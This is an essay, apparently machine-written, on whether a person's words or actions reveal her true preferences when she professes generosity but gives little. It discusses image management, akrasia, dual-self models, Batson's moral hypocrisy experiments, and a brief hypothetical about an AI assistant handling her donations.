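# Hypocrisy, weakness of will or two selves: what the gap between professed and enacted values says about a person's true preferences

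## The gap between professed and enacted values, and three ways to read it

People often profess values, especially generous ones, that they do not act on. Philosophers, psychologists and economists have studied this gap under several names, including hypocrisy, weakness of will and self-control problems. They disagree about whether a person's words or actions show what she really wants.

A woman who earns $60,000 a year says that she cares about the distant poor and means to give 10% of her income, or $6,000, to charities that help them. Year after year she gives $600, or 1%, and still says that she means to give 10%.

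On the image-management reading, she talks about giving because the talk makes her look good to others or to herself. Her conduct shows her true preference, which is to keep the other $5,400.

On the weakness-of-will reading, she sincerely believes that giving 10% is the best use of the money but doesn't give it when the time comes. Philosophers call this akrasia, which means acting freely and intentionally against one's own better judgement. Her true preference is to give 10%, and the $600 shows only how far she fell short.

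On the dual-self reading, she contains something like two agents, which the economists Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin called a planner and a doer. The planner cares about her whole lifetime and wants to give 10%, while the doer cares only about the present and wants to spend the money now. Both preferences are hers, so to name her true preference, we must first decide how much each should count.

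### Stated, revealed, endorsed and true preferences

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a comparison between two things from a person's own point of view. "I would rather give $6,000 to the poor than spend it on myself" expresses a preference, but "I care about the poor" does not, because it includes no comparison.

A *stated preference* is what a person says she prefers. A *revealed preference* is what an observer infers from her choices, assuming that people choose what they prefer. In the simplest version, if she picks X from a set of options that includes Y, she reveals that X is at least as good as Y for her. Economists add a consistency test, the weak axiom of revealed preference. If she picks X when Y is available, she must never pick Y and leave X from another set that contains both. The woman passes this test because every year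 she could give 1% or 10%, and she always gives 1%. Her giving is puzzling only if her words also count as evidence of what she prefers.

Before economists relied on choices, they largely agreed that people act to get pleasure, and that differences in the quantity of pleasure help explain their decisions. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately. In 1938 Paul Samuelson went further, proposing to define preferences by choices alone, with no reference to mental states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists have largely not followed him that far, and the view that preferences are psychological states seems to dominate today. But many economists still trust what people choose more than what they say.

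Their main reason is that people bear costs when they act on a preference but not when they merely state one, a point made in Cato Unbound's *Revealing Revealed Preferences*, a reply to Thaler. Economists call costless statements "cheap talk". *The Precarious Case of the True Preferences* (Špecián, 2019) illustrates how strictly one can apply the idea, using Thaler's story about dinner guests who eat half a bowl of cashews in five minutes and are happy when he hides the bowl. Suppose the guests had said they wanted to stop but kept eating. A strict believer in revealed preference would infer only that they preferred eating cashews while complaining about it to eating cashews while discussing the weather. By the same logic, the woman prefers keeping her money while talking about charity to keeping it while talking about something else.

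There is also a moral reason for trusting choices. Economists traditionally hold that people know best what is good for them and that others should let them choose. Someone who sets a person's choices aside in favour of what she "really" wants may end up imposing his own opinion of what she should want.

Choices still need to be interpreted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a polite dinner guest who turns down the last apple in the fruit basket but would take it if there were also an orange. An observer who saw only the refusal would wrongly conclude that she would rather have nothing than an apple.

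Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, make a broader case for listening to what people say. They cite figures from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, according to which 70% of American smokers want to quit and 41% had stopped for a day or more in the previous year while trying to. They also describe a company where two-thirds of survey respondents thought they were saving too little for retirement. A third of these undersavers planned to raise their contributions within two months, but almost none did. The savings result could make a sceptic discount what people say, and Beshears and colleagues agree that nobody should take self-reports at face value and that people sometimes say things to send a signal about themselves. They reply that people also act to send signals, and that a good model of decision-making should explain both the words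 and the behaviour. The woman, too, may give even her $600 partly for show.

A person can state a preference without endorsing it. An *endorsed value* is one that she says she holds and, on reflection, wants to be moved by. An *enacted value* is one that would explain what she actually does. The woman may say she values generosity, but she endorses it only if, on reflection, she wants her concern for the poor to decide what happens to the money.

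Endorsement therefore involves preferences about one's own preferences. Sider's *Frankfurt's Compatibilism* summarizes the standard terms, which come from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as give the money away or buy a new kitchen. A second-order desire is a desire to have some first-order desire. A person has a second-order volition when she wants a particular desire to be her will, meaning the desire that succeeds in producing action. Frankfurt contrasted the "wanton", who does not care which of his conflicting desires he acts on, with the unwilling addict, who does care but acts on the desire he wants to resist. In a passage quoted in lecture notes from Pomona College, Frankfurt held that this addict can meaningfully describe what moves him to take the drug as "a force other than his own". If the weakness-of-will reading is correct,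 the woman could say something similar about the kitchen.

*True preference* is the hardest of these terms. It means the preference that ought to count as the person's own, and deciding which one ought to count requires a value judgement that no record of what people say or pay can settle. One popular proposal is to look for what the philosopher Richard Arneson called "ideally considered" preferences, which are those a person would have after thorough deliberation, with full relevant information, in a calm mood and without errors of reasoning. But nobody has ever been in that condition. Špecián adds that such a search often presupposes a coherent set of preferences underneath the mistakes, which people may not have.

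Some writers think the dispute over true preferences is mostly about labels. *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?* compares a cynical theory, on which a drinker who claims to want to quit really wants to drink, with a naive theory, on which he really wants to quit. It concludes that both theories describe the same mind, in which conscious thought produces the words and unconscious processes produce the drinking, and that they differ only in which side is called real. This seems to go somewhat too far, because someone who professes a value purely to impress others has no reason to struggle in private, and the same essay mentions private struggles with procrastination. Still, two people could agree on every fact about the woman and disagree about her true preference.

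### Cases that only resemble the gap

Many people would call the woman a hypocrite. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle defined hypocrisy as trying to appear moved by a motive other than one's real one, a definition Szabados rejects in *Hypocrisy*. By Ryle's definition, she is a hypocrite only if the image-management reading is correct. A mismatch between word and deed is much more common than hypocrisy. In *Hypocrisy, Change of Mind, and Weakness of Will* (1999), Szabados and Soifer find one in typical cases of all three, and describe the boundaries between them as fuzzy. Some mismatches don't raise the question of true preference and can be set aside.

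**A change of mind.** The woman might have promised 10% at twenty-five and decided at forty that foreign charity does little good. Her conduct would then conflict with what she used to say but match what she says now. Fritz (2023), in *Understanding the Dangers of Mind Changes in Political Leadership*, holds that genuinely changing one's mind is not hypocritical, though there are reasons to suspect politicians who claim to have done so. It can be hard to tell whether a change is genuine. *Hypocrisy is Vicious, Value-Expressing Inconsistency* describes a geologist who calls it deeply immoral to work for an oil company, learns that the starting salary is $500,000, and a few weeks later has taken such a job because the climate science now strikes her as "murkier". The order of events doesn't show whether the salary only prompted her to read more, in which case she may have changed her mind honestly,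 or also distorted how she read.

**Ignorance of the consequences.** People choose based on what they believe, so a choice based on a false belief is poor evidence of what they value. Beshears and colleagues give the example of workers who put all their retirement savings into their own employer's shares. In surveys, workers on average rate such shares as less risky than a diversified fund, so this choice probably reflects some confusion about risk as well as any preference. The woman might likewise believe that her monthly payment comes to 10% because she has misplaced a decimal point. If she raises the payment when told of the error, there was no gap between her values and her conduct. But if she avoided adding up her donations because she suspected she would not like the total, her ignorance is partly her own doing, and the original question remains open.

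**Inability.** If she loses her job, or if her debts absorb everything above rent and food, then giving 1% reveals very little about what she prefers. According to a commenter on *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?*, the economist Bryan Caplan sets a demanding test of inability. He argues that people with obsessive-compulsive disorder could stop washing their hands if someone held a gun to their heads, so they must prefer to go on washing. The commenter passes on a good reply, which is that a person with a broken foot could also climb the stairs at gunpoint, yet we do not conclude that she just prefers the ground floor. What someone can do under an extreme threat is a bad guide to what she can do on an ordinary day. There is still a grey area, because a weak enough will begins to look like an inability. Financially, the woman is well outside this grey area, since she has the $5,400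 and spends it on other things.

**A sincere value outweighed by another.** This case is the hardest to distinguish from a genuine gap between professed and enacted values. The Cato Unbound essayist says he wants to be rich, yet he spends time and money taking his sons to baseball games. He suggests that his stated goal was "a highly conditional statement", meaning that he wants to be rich provided he need not work very hard or give up much in the short term. Philosophers would say that he has a partial preference for being rich, which concerns one aspect of his life, and a total preference, all things considered, for the life he leads. The woman may be in the same position. If she says "I would love to give 10%, but my children's school fees matter more", she is neither a fraud nor weak-willed, because she has compared two things she values and chosen the one she values more.

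But anyone can explain away any gap by adding an unspoken condition of this kind. The best check is to ask her about the comparison directly. If she says she has thought about the school fees, the holidays and the kitchen and still judges it best to give 10%, an observer who still insists that the price outweighs the value must hold that she is wrong, or insincere, about her own ranking. The observer is then no longer describing a harmless case of competing values, and the explanation comes close to the image-management reading.

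So the gap is real when the woman still professes the value today, knows how much she gives, could afford to give more, and has already taken the cost into account. Even then, she may not be able to tell which reading is correct. *Moral Weakness, Self-Deception and Self-Knowledge* argues that when people call themselves morally weak, they cannot tell from the evidence immediately available to them whether they are instead deceiving themselves about their moral beliefs.

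### What an AI acting for her could do

The question becomes practical once someone else handles the woman's money. Suppose an AI assistant is authorized to make payments from her bank account. It could set up a donation of $500 a month that she could cancel, leave her $50 a month as it is, or ask her what she wants.

If her will is weak, the $500 donation gives her something she wants but has not managed on her own. If she is managing her image, it costs her $5,400 a year that she would rather keep, and she may find it embarrassing to cancel. If she is both a planner and a doer, the assistant has sided with the planner against the doer.

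Employers have faced a similar choice with retirement savings plans, and the results suggest that none of these options is neutral. Laibson (2010) reports that in a typical American firm, 40% of employees participate after a year of employment if they have to sign up themselves, 90% if the firm enrols them automatically and lets them opt out, and 70% if it requires them to choose. Laibson asks which of these rates should be taken to show the employees' preferences, given that all three come from real behaviour. The way the choice is presented very likely affects charitable giving too, though the size of the effect may well differ because a donation benefits someone other than the donor.

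Asking her seems most respectful, but her answer would be one more stated preference, and she has given the same one every year. It might also depend on when she is asked. Beshears and colleagues observe that one can ask a diner, either while she is trying on a wedding dress or while she is looking at the dessert tray, how many courses she plans to eat. Similarly, an assistant could ask the woman about her giving just after she has read about a famine or on the day the bill for the kitchen arrives.

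## First reading: the professed value is image management

The economist Bryan Caplan would not put much weight on the woman's answer, whenever the assistant asked for it. He thinks that people who complain about their own weak self-control are often just trying to look better. In a post on Econlib (2014), he imagines a man who sincerely prefers alcohol to his family and loses his wife and children because of his drinking. The man still probably won't admit this preference, because people judge a sinner more harshly if he doesn't repent. If he says that he was a fool, he gets some pity and can go on drinking, whereas he would get horrified looks for saying that he likes whiskey better than his wife and children.

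Psychologists call this social desirability bias. Another post on Econlib (2014) defines it as a tendency to answer questions in ways that others will view favourably, by over-reporting good behaviour or under-reporting bad. Caplan, in *How to Make Defending the Undefendable Defensible*, lists altruism, patriotism, piety and tolerance among the qualities that people exaggerate. He thinks the habit is part of ordinary speech. Someone who turns down a party with "Sorry, I can't" usually could come but would rather not, and on Econlib (2018) he interprets "I can't stop drinking" the same way. If he is right, the woman who says she never quite manages to give 10% is making a polite excuse. He also points out that few people sign contracts that would penalise them for breaking their resolutions.

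### The gun-to-the-head test

*The Economics of Szasz* (Caplan, 2006) gives the theory behind these remarks. Economists explain what a person does by her preferences and her constraints. Paralysis is a constraint because it stops a person from walking, and so is flu, because it limits how fast and how far she can walk. Caplan argues that most mental disorders don't limit what people can do and amount to preferences that few others share. In his view, an alcoholic has an unusually strong taste for alcohol and gives up his career or his family for it, as other people give up one good thing for another. He rarely admits this because expressing regret is "an excellent way to deflect social and legal sanctions".

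Caplan sorts the hard cases with his question about the gun. A drinker who would stop at gunpoint prefers to keep drinking, and one who wouldn't stop even then very likely can't. Caplan adds that much milder incentives often work. Drug users buy less when prices rise, and many heavy users of alcohol and drugs will quit for a moderate payment. The woman is an easy case because she would find the other $5,400 at gunpoint, so Caplan would say that she prefers to keep it.

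The reply that someone with a broken foot would also climb the stairs at gunpoint applies to many other illnesses. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander has argued with Caplan about this for years. In *Contra Contra Contra Caplan On Psych* (2020), Alexander recalls a bout of shingles that made him scratch himself embarrassingly often, though he would have sat on his hands if someone had held a gun to his head. People can also hold back a cough, and someone with a migraine would sit in a bright, noisy room to save her life. By Caplan's test, shingles would therefore count as a preference for scratching, and a migraine as a preference for lying in the dark. Caplan replies on Econlib that physical illness changes both what people can do and what they want to do. When he is ill, he can lift less weight, and he also doesn't feel like lifting any. Alexander considers this irrelevant, because people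 with flu complain about feeling too ill to work, not about how much they can lift.

In *Sure, Whatever, Let's Try Another Contra Caplan On Mental Illness*, Alexander also denies that there is a clean line between preferences and constraints. He imagines that he normally tires and stops after running 5 km. A demon threatens to kill him unless he runs another kilometre, and he manages it. The demon keeps making new threats until Alexander collapses somewhere after 7.1 km. By Caplan's test, he merely preferred not to run from 5 to 7.1 km and was unable to run further. But the last stretch he managed and the first one he didn't were hard for him in the same way.

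The test shows that an option was open to someone, but concluding that the woman prefers not to give requires defining "prefers" as "chooses when nobody is threatening her", and the three readings disagree about whether to define it that way. Also, at gunpoint she would be comparing a new kitchen with her life, not with a donation.

Alexander's *Contra Caplan on Mental Illness* describes a case that does more damage to Caplan's view. An alcoholic stops drinking and attends Alcoholics Anonymous three times a week for three years. One bad day he gets drunk, and he is so ashamed that he attempts suicide. After he recovers, he goes back to the meetings. If his repentance is a cover for a preference to drink, he attended meetings for years and nearly died to cover up a single night that most people would have forgiven. Caplan concedes that a model with several selves might fit a moderate drug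 user who says he wants to quit, though not a hard-core addict who wants only to be left alone. Alexander replies that most people with addictions do want to be rid of them, so the concession covers most of them.

The woman is much more like the drinker in Caplan's story than like the man in Alcoholics Anonymous. She repeats her intention every year, and as far as anyone can tell she has given up nothing for it. Caplan's reading is most plausible for people like her.

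### Believing one's own signal

She might protest that she isn't lying, and that she never planned to keep the money and tell everyone she's generous. Defenders of the image-management reading can accept this. The biologist Robert Trivers argued that natural selection may favour self-deception because it helps people deceive others. Someone who believes her own story is more convincing than a liar, who has to remember two stories and hide her nervousness. The economist Robin Hanson has applied the idea to everyday life, arguing that people hide selfish motives from themselves so that they can deny them sincerely.

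On this account, the woman's sincerity is part of how the signal works. She believes she cares about the distant poor, feels warm when she says so and may feel guilty in December when she looks at her bank statement. Her listeners notice the warmth and trust her more. Meanwhile, some process she can't observe keeps the donation at $50 a month.

This makes the reading much harder to refute, because critics can no longer do so by showing that she means what she says. But a version compatible with any degree of sincerity predicts very little, and some writers conclude that it differs from the weakness-of-will reading only in which side of the mind it treats as real. Still, if the belief exists to impress other people, it should influence her conduct mainly where they can see it or where acting on it requires little sacrifice. A woman who cancelled her holiday three years running to give more,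 and told nobody, would be hard to explain in this way.

### A model of giving for show

The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole built formal models of people who do good partly for the sake of their image. A simple model in their style looks like this:

*U* = *v* − *c* + *w* × *R*

Here *U* is how good an option is for the person overall. The intrinsic value *v* is what the act is worth to her for its own sake, and *c* is its cost. *R* is the generosity that observers infer from what she does, and *w* is how much she cares about what they infer.

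The numbers in this example are invented. The woman values each dollar that reaches the poor at five cents of her own money. Observers rate people's generosity in points, each worth $400 to her. They give no points to someone who donates nothing, 3 to someone who gives 1% and 8 to someone who gives 10%.

| Gift | Intrinsic value | Cost | Image, if observed | Total, observed | Total, unobserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
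| $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $600 | $30 | $600 | $1,200 | $630 | −$570 |
| $6,000 | $300 | $6,000 | $3,200 | −$2,500 | −$5,700 |

She gives $600 when other people can see her donations, because a gift that size earns much of the credit of one ten times as large, and she gives nothing when nobody can see. She cares about the poor in both cases, but she values a dollar for them only as much as five cents for herself.

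The table assumes how many points observers award. In a full model, their ratings have to be correct on average. Suppose, for example, that the intrinsic value of a good deed varies evenly across people from 0 to 1, and that everyone has to give up 0.8 to do it. With nobody watching, only the fifth of people who value the deed above 0.8 will do it. Now suppose that people are watching and that everyone cares about their image with a weight of 0.6. Observers know that those who do the deed must value it more than some cutoff *k*, so they credit each of them with the average value above the cutoff, (1 + *k*)/2, and everyone else with the average below it, *k*/2. The difference is always 1/2, so doing the deed is worth an extra 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.3 in image. A person exactly at the cutoff is indifferent, so *k* − 0.8 + 0.3 = 0, which gives *k* = 0.5.

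Half the population now does the good deed in public, but only a fifth would do it in private, so three in five of those who do it in public would stop if nobody were looking. Observers know this proportion but can't tell which individuals would stop.

Talk works differently because it requires no sacrifice. If saying "I mean to give 10%" made people think better of the speaker, everyone would say it, and listeners would learn almost nothing. But someone who then refused to say it might stand out as unusually selfish. So the woman could have good reason to keep professing her intention even if it doesn't impress anyone much.

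The observer can also be the woman herself. People learn what they are like partly from what they do, which Prelec and Bodner (2003) call "self-signaling" in *Self-signaling and self-control*. A woman who gives $600 anonymously may be paying to think well of herself. The model can therefore explain secret giving, but this means that secret giving is no longer clear evidence against it. Researchers need situations in which people can look good, to others or to themselves, without making the sacrifices that being good requires.

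### Batson's coin-flip experiments

The social psychologist C. Daniel Batson built such a situation. He contrasts moral integrity, the goal of being moral, with moral hypocrisy, the goal of appearing moral while avoiding, if possible, the sacrifices that being moral requires. His first paper in the series, *In a Very Different Voice* (1997), reports three studies with 80 female undergraduates. *Moral Hypocrisy and Acting for Reasons* (Sie, 2015) describes the procedure in detail.

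Each participant had to divide two tasks between herself and another participant. One task was easy and could earn a raffle ticket for a $30 prize. The other was dull and earned nothing. The experimenters told her that the two of them would never meet and that the other participant wouldn't know anyone had chosen. She then decided alone behind a closed door. In the first study, where the experimenters did not mention morality, 16 of 20 participants took the better task, and only one of them later called this moral. On a scale where 9 meant "morally right", those who took the better task rated their choice at 4.4 on average, and those who gave it away rated theirs at 8.4.

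In the second study, the experimenters told participants that most people thought it fairest to give each person an equal chance at the better task, and left a coin in a sealed wrapper for anyone who wanted to use it. Ten of the 20 participants flipped the coin, and nine of those ten took the better task. A fair coin would favour at least nine of ten flippers only about once in 93 repetitions of the study, so some of them almost certainly ignored or reinterpreted the result. Of the ten who didn't flip, nine also took the better task. Flipping the coin therefore didn't change how many people took the better task, but those who took it after flipping felt much better about their choice, rating it at 7.11, against 3.56 for those who took it without flipping.

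In the third study, participants could let the experimenter assign the tasks. They were more likely to accept the assignment when it gave them the better task.

When the experimenters said that the other participant would find out how the decision was made, more people used the coin (80%), but about as many as before ended up with the better task. The image model predicts this if people can get credit for a fair procedure without giving up the better task.

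Batson's team then tried to find out how the flippers deceived themselves. They might have waited until the coin landed to decide which side stood for what. Batson, Thompson and colleagues (1999), in *Moral Hypocrisy*, ruled this out by labeling the coin to show who would get the better task. Flippers still took it far more often than chance. They might also have avoided comparing what they did with the standard they had just accepted. To test this, the researchers hung a mirror in the room, since earlier studies had found that people cheat less when made aware of themselves. With the mirror there, those who flipped no longer did better than chance. Among those who didn't flip, the share who took the better task fell to 62%.

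The mirror had less effect when the experimenters left out the remark about an equal chance. Some of the cheating came back, and four participants now said that the most moral choice was to give themselves the better task, an answer no one had given before. Five others said no way of dividing the tasks was morally right. Batson took this as further evidence of hypocrisy, arguing that people who can't avoid looking at their own conduct change the standard instead. But the group contained only about 14 people, so these answers are weak evidence for any interpretation.

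Nobody else was watching participants, with or without the mirror, so the mirror changed how much attention they paid to themselves. The result is hard to explain if people manage their image only for others, but it fits the idea that participants wanted to look moral in their own eyes. It would also fit a weak-willed person who accepts a standard but loses sight of it when a prize is within reach.

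*Moral hypocrisy* (Batson, Thompson and Chen, 2002) tested two other explanations that critics had offered for the earlier results. The first was that participants misreported the toss because social standards weren't on their minds, and the first study found no support for this. The second was that flippers felt better about themselves on average only because some of them had honestly won. In the second study, the experimenters watched through a tiny opening in the paper covering a window, so they knew who had cheated. Sie reports that people who lost the toss but took the better task anyway rated their choice at 5.56, compared with 3.89 for people who took it without flipping. That difference is smaller than in the original study, but it wasn't due to honest winners.

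Another follow-up, which the team did not publish separately, complicates this reading. Batson and his colleague Elizabeth Thompson describe it in *Why Don't Moral People Act Morally?* (2001). Participants could flip the coin themselves or let the experimenter flip it. Of those who wanted to use a coin, 80% chose the experimenter's flip. Someone who only wanted to look moral had no reason to give up the chance to cheat, unless she thought the experimenter's flip would look even better. When the researchers said that poor performance on the worse task would bring mild but uncomfortable electric shocks, the share choosing the experimenter's flip fell to 25%, and half of the participants simply gave themselves the better task.

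Batson and Thompson call this "overpowered integrity". People at first mean to be moral, then abandon the goal when they see the personal sacrifice it requires. This is closer to weakness of will than to image management in Caplan's sense, although some participants may have calmly decided that fairness wasn't worth an electric shock. Batson and Thompson concluded that both hypocrisy and overpowered integrity occur. Batson later reached a harsher conclusion in *What's Wrong with Morality?* (2011), finding considerable evidence of moral hypocrisy and very little of moral integrity.

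### Sample sizes and replications

Batson's most famous result, nine out of ten, comes from a sample of ten people, but other researchers have used his design with many more. Dong, van Prooijen and van Lange (2019), in *Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy*, ran three online studies with 1,151 participants in total. Each participant divided a five-minute and a twenty-minute arithmetic task between herself and an anonymous partner. She could assign the tasks directly or use a randomizer, which was her own coin in two of the studies and a computer program in the other. Of those who used the randomizer, 68%, 88% and 69% in the three studies reported a result that gave them the short task.

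If the randomizers were fair, about half of these people should have won honestly. The excess over half implies that roughly 37%, 76% and 39% of those who lost claimed to have won. The same calculation for Batson's ten flippers gives 80%. So the effect replicates, but in the two studies with a private coin it was about half as strong as in Batson's.

The studies also found some honest people. In the first study, 19 of the 218 participants chose the long task directly, and another 32 accepted it after using the coin. Nearly a quarter of the sample took the longer task when they could easily have avoided it. In the other two studies, the figures were 14% and 19%. A defender of the image-management reading can say that these people were protecting their self-image, but they accepted fifteen minutes of arithmetic to do so.

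Dong and colleagues also tried to make some participants feel morally superior, for example by having them recall a time they behaved better than someone else. Those who felt superior, especially if being moral was important to how they saw themselves, were less likely to take the short task openly, but they were no less likely to cheat with the randomizer. This is what one would expect if feeling virtuous makes people want to look virtuous. But in the first study the effect on open choices was fairly weak and appeared only in combination with how much participants identified with being moral.

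Other experiments bear on whether hypocrites deceive themselves. *Moral hypocrisy: impression management or self-deception?* reports three studies with 256 participants, using dictator games, in which one person decides how to divide money and the other has no say. Participants would let a supposedly fair coin decide the payoffs only if they could fudge the result. The researchers infer that the hypocrites knew what they were doing. The participants' behavior conflicts with Batson's unpublished study, in which most people who wanted to use a coin chose one they couldn't control. Perhaps people behave differently when dividing money than when dividing chores, but neither result is strong enough to settle the matter.

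In *Are Proselfs More Deceptive and Hypocritical?* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2018), participants had between 8 and 14 units of money to share with someone who didn't know the total. A participant with 12 units could say there were 8, hand over 4 and seem fair. In the first experiment, with 147 participants, those who generally cared more about their own payoff told more such lies when the recipient would never learn the truth. The others lied at about the same rate whether or not the truth would come out. The prospect of exposure had no detectable effect on how much people gave. In a second experiment, with 445 participants, people lied less when an outside reviewer would see both the true and the reported totals and rank their offers. So people seem to differ a good deal in how much they care about their image, and a given reading of the gap may fit some people better than others.

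Sun, Yang and colleagues (2025) used Batson's task in *When Fast Thinking Meets Bad Emotion*. They found that people in a neutral mood showed a smaller gap between word and deed when they had to keep a string of letters and numbers in mind. One explanation is that excusing oneself takes mental effort. But the gap seemed to grow when people had first tired themselves out on a task that demands self-control, though that result fell just short of statistical significance. Such a result would fit weakness of will, which one would expect mental fatigue to worsen.

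The one prominent failure to replicate in research on moral hypocrisy concerns a different claim. In 2007, the psychologists Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno reported that people are more forgiving of a wrong when a member of their own group commits it. Robertson and colleagues (2024), in *Preregistered Replication and Extension of "Moral Hypocrisy: Social Groups and the Flexibility of Virtue"*, tested this with 610 Americans in artificial groups and 606 Democrats and Republicans. They did not reproduce the original pattern, but they found favouritism towards the participants' own side in the artificial groups and hostility towards the other side in the political ones. Their result weakens the claim that people apply looser moral standards to their own group. It does not directly address whether someone alone in a room will lie about a coin flip, because no participant had to choose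 between a standard and a prize.

### Avoiding the information or the request

People can also protect their image by not finding out what generosity would require. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang (2007) gave people a choice between $6 for themselves with $1 for a stranger, and $5 for each of them. About three-quarters chose the equal split. In another version, participants knew what each option paid them but not what it paid the stranger. Half the time the payoffs were the same as before, and half the time the $6 option was also better for the stranger. Participants could find out which case they were in for free by clicking a button, but nearly half didn't. The economists call the room for selfishness created by this ignorance "moral wiggle room". A meta-analysis of such experiments by Linh Vu and colleagues (2023), covering more than 6,500 participants, found that 40% avoided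 the information and that altruistic choices fell by about 16 percentage points compared with when everyone was told how their choice would affect the other person.

In a related experiment, Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes (2006) gave people $10 to share with a stranger, then offered to let them take $9 and leave without the stranger ever learning that there had been anything to share. About a third took the offer. This choice is odd for a purely selfish person, who could have kept all $10, and for a generous one, who could have kept $9 and given away $1. It makes sense if people will pay a dollar to keep the stranger from knowing they refused to share. When the stranger wouldn't learn about the game in any case, almost nobody paid to leave.

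The quiet exit is probably the clearest evidence that people will give up money to protect their image. Leaving made these people poorer, so they weren't giving in to a temptation to keep money. The woman might do something similar if she crossed the street to avoid a fundraiser for famine relief. An observer could then reasonably suspect that much of her usual giving is a response to being asked. But the same experiments don't show what she would do if she could neither hide nor be seen. In the hidden-information game, after all, more than half of the participants chose to find out how their decision would affect someone else.

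### Looking moral to oneself

Sie, a philosopher, accepts Batson's data but rejects his conclusion that people care only about appearing moral. She first questions whether his participants did anything wrong by their own standards. If two people kneel down to help a stranger pick up spilled groceries and notice an expensive bracelet at the same moment, it would be awkward for one of them just to grab it. But if one of them finds the bracelet before the other arrives, few people would think she has to toss a coin for it. Batson's participants were in some ways like the person who arrives first, because they chose alone, with the other participant out of sight. The suggestion that an equal chance was the fair solution came from the experimenters.

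If Sie is right, the participants who said in front of the mirror that they could fairly take the better task may have been seeing the situation more clearly, rather than making excuses as Batson thought. She also cites evidence that people answer moral questions about an ideal world. They predict their own behaviour much better when researchers ask them separately what they would ideally do and what they will actually do. The assistant could ask the woman both questions. If she answers "10% in an ideal world, and about 1% next year", then she never intended to give $6,000, and the gap is smaller than it looked. But Sie's reply doesn't explain the case of someone who insists that she fully intends to give 10% next year and then doesn't.

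Sie's other argument concerns the people who did deceive themselves. A person who was indifferent to morality would have had no reason to flip the coin, because she was alone and could have taken the better task without anyone knowing. Someone who flips it, ignores the result and still feels that she was fair must already care about being fair, or at least about thinking of herself as fair. Sie concludes that people care so much about morality that it can lead them to deceive themselves about their motives.

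This is a good reply to the claim that the professed value is empty. It is less effective against the claim that conduct shows what a person prefers, because caring about being a fair person is different from caring about what happens to the other participant. The woman may badly want to be generous and still care very little whether a child she will never meet gets medicine. Her moral concern would then be real, but a $600 donation and a sincere speech may be enough to satisfy it.

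## Second reading: the value is real and the will is weak

On the weakness-of-will reading, the woman cares about the child as well as about being generous. She judges that giving $6,000 would be the best use of the money, but she spends most of it on a kitchen. Some philosophers have denied that anyone can freely act against their own judgment in this way. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates says that nobody keeps doing one thing while believing he could do something better.

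The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) describes a modern version of this view, which R. M. Hare defended in 1952. Hare held that judgements like "I ought to give" are meant to guide conduct, so they must answer the question "What shall I do?" Only an instruction to oneself, such as "Let me give", answers it, and anyone who sincerely accepts an instruction carries it out if she can. So if the woman says she ought to give but doesn't, either an irresistible desire has made her unable to, or she doesn't really think she ought to and means only that most people would say she should. The second possibility is close to the image-management reading, except that Hare makes it true by definition and needs no evidence about her motives.

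J. L. Austin doubted that giving in to temptation always involves losing control. He imagined taking two portions of ice cream at a college dinner where there was one for each guest, without snatching them or wolfing them down. People often succumb to temptation, he wrote, "with calm and even with finesse". If he is right, someone could spend months calmly planning to buy a kitchen and still be giving in to temptation.

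### Davidson's three statements

In 1970 Donald Davidson explained why weakness of will is so puzzling. Each of these statements looks true:

1. If a person wants to do one thing more than another, and believes she is free to do either, then she will do the first if she intentionally does either.
2. If she judges that it would be better to do one thing than another, then she wants to do it more.
3. People sometimes intentionally do one thing while judging that it would be better to do another that they believe is open to them.

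*A Critique of Davidson on Weakness of the Will* describes the three claims as an apparently inconsistent triad, because accepting any two seems to require rejecting the third. If the woman judges that giving is better, she must want that more than she wants the kitchen. If she wants it more, she will give. But she buys the kitchen.

Davidson's solution was to distinguish conditional judgements from unconditional ones. When the woman deliberates, she judges that giving is better in view of what $6,000 would do in a poor country, and that the kitchen is better in view of the broken oven. She then concludes that giving is better in view of all the considerations. Davidson thought that even this judgement is conditional, because it is relative to a set of considerations, and that it therefore differs from the unconditional judgement that giving is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares her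 to Hercule Poirot, who may see that the evidence on balance points to Colonel Mustard without yet concluding that Mustard did it.

On Davidson's account, the weak-willed person never moves from the conditional judgement to the unconditional one. A judgement leads to wanting only when it is unconditional, so all three statements can be true if "judging" in the third means judging all things considered. She hasn't contradicted herself, but she has broken what Davidson called the principle of continence, that people should do what they judge best given all the relevant reasons they have. She had a reason to buy the kitchen, but in her own view she had no adequate reason to buy it rather than give.

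The main difficulty is that some people seem to reach the unconditional judgement and still act against it. Michael Bratman's example is Sam, who is depressed and well into a bottle of wine although he needs a clear head in the morning. A friend assumes that Sam must have decided it was best to drink. Sam replies that he isn't that stupid. He thinks it would be best to abstain, but he is drinking anyway. Davidson has to hold that Sam hasn't reached a final verdict, though nothing suggests that he is waiting for more evidence. According to Tenenbaum, Davidson held that the weak-willed agent unconditionally accepts that what she is doing is better, and many philosophers reject this. Davidson's view would support much of what believers in revealed preference claim, since the woman's purchase would show that her final verdict favoured the kitchen.

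Others reject the link between judging an act better and wanting it more. *Plato, Hare and Davidson on akrasia* (1980) argues that Davidson merely rephrased the problem and should have dropped that link. Alfred Mele thinks the strength of a desire can fail to match the value a person places on its object, for instance when the reward is close at hand. Economists model this effect as present bias. Mele's view seems the most natural description of the woman, who judges that giving is better but wants the kitchen more. Critics reply that if a desire drives someone to act against her own judgement, she looks compelled. Gary Watson answered in a 1977 paper that a compulsive desire would defeat anyone with normal self-control, whereas a weak-willed person gives in to a desire that normal self-control could resist. By that test the woman seems weak-willed, since most people can resist a kitchen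 brochure.

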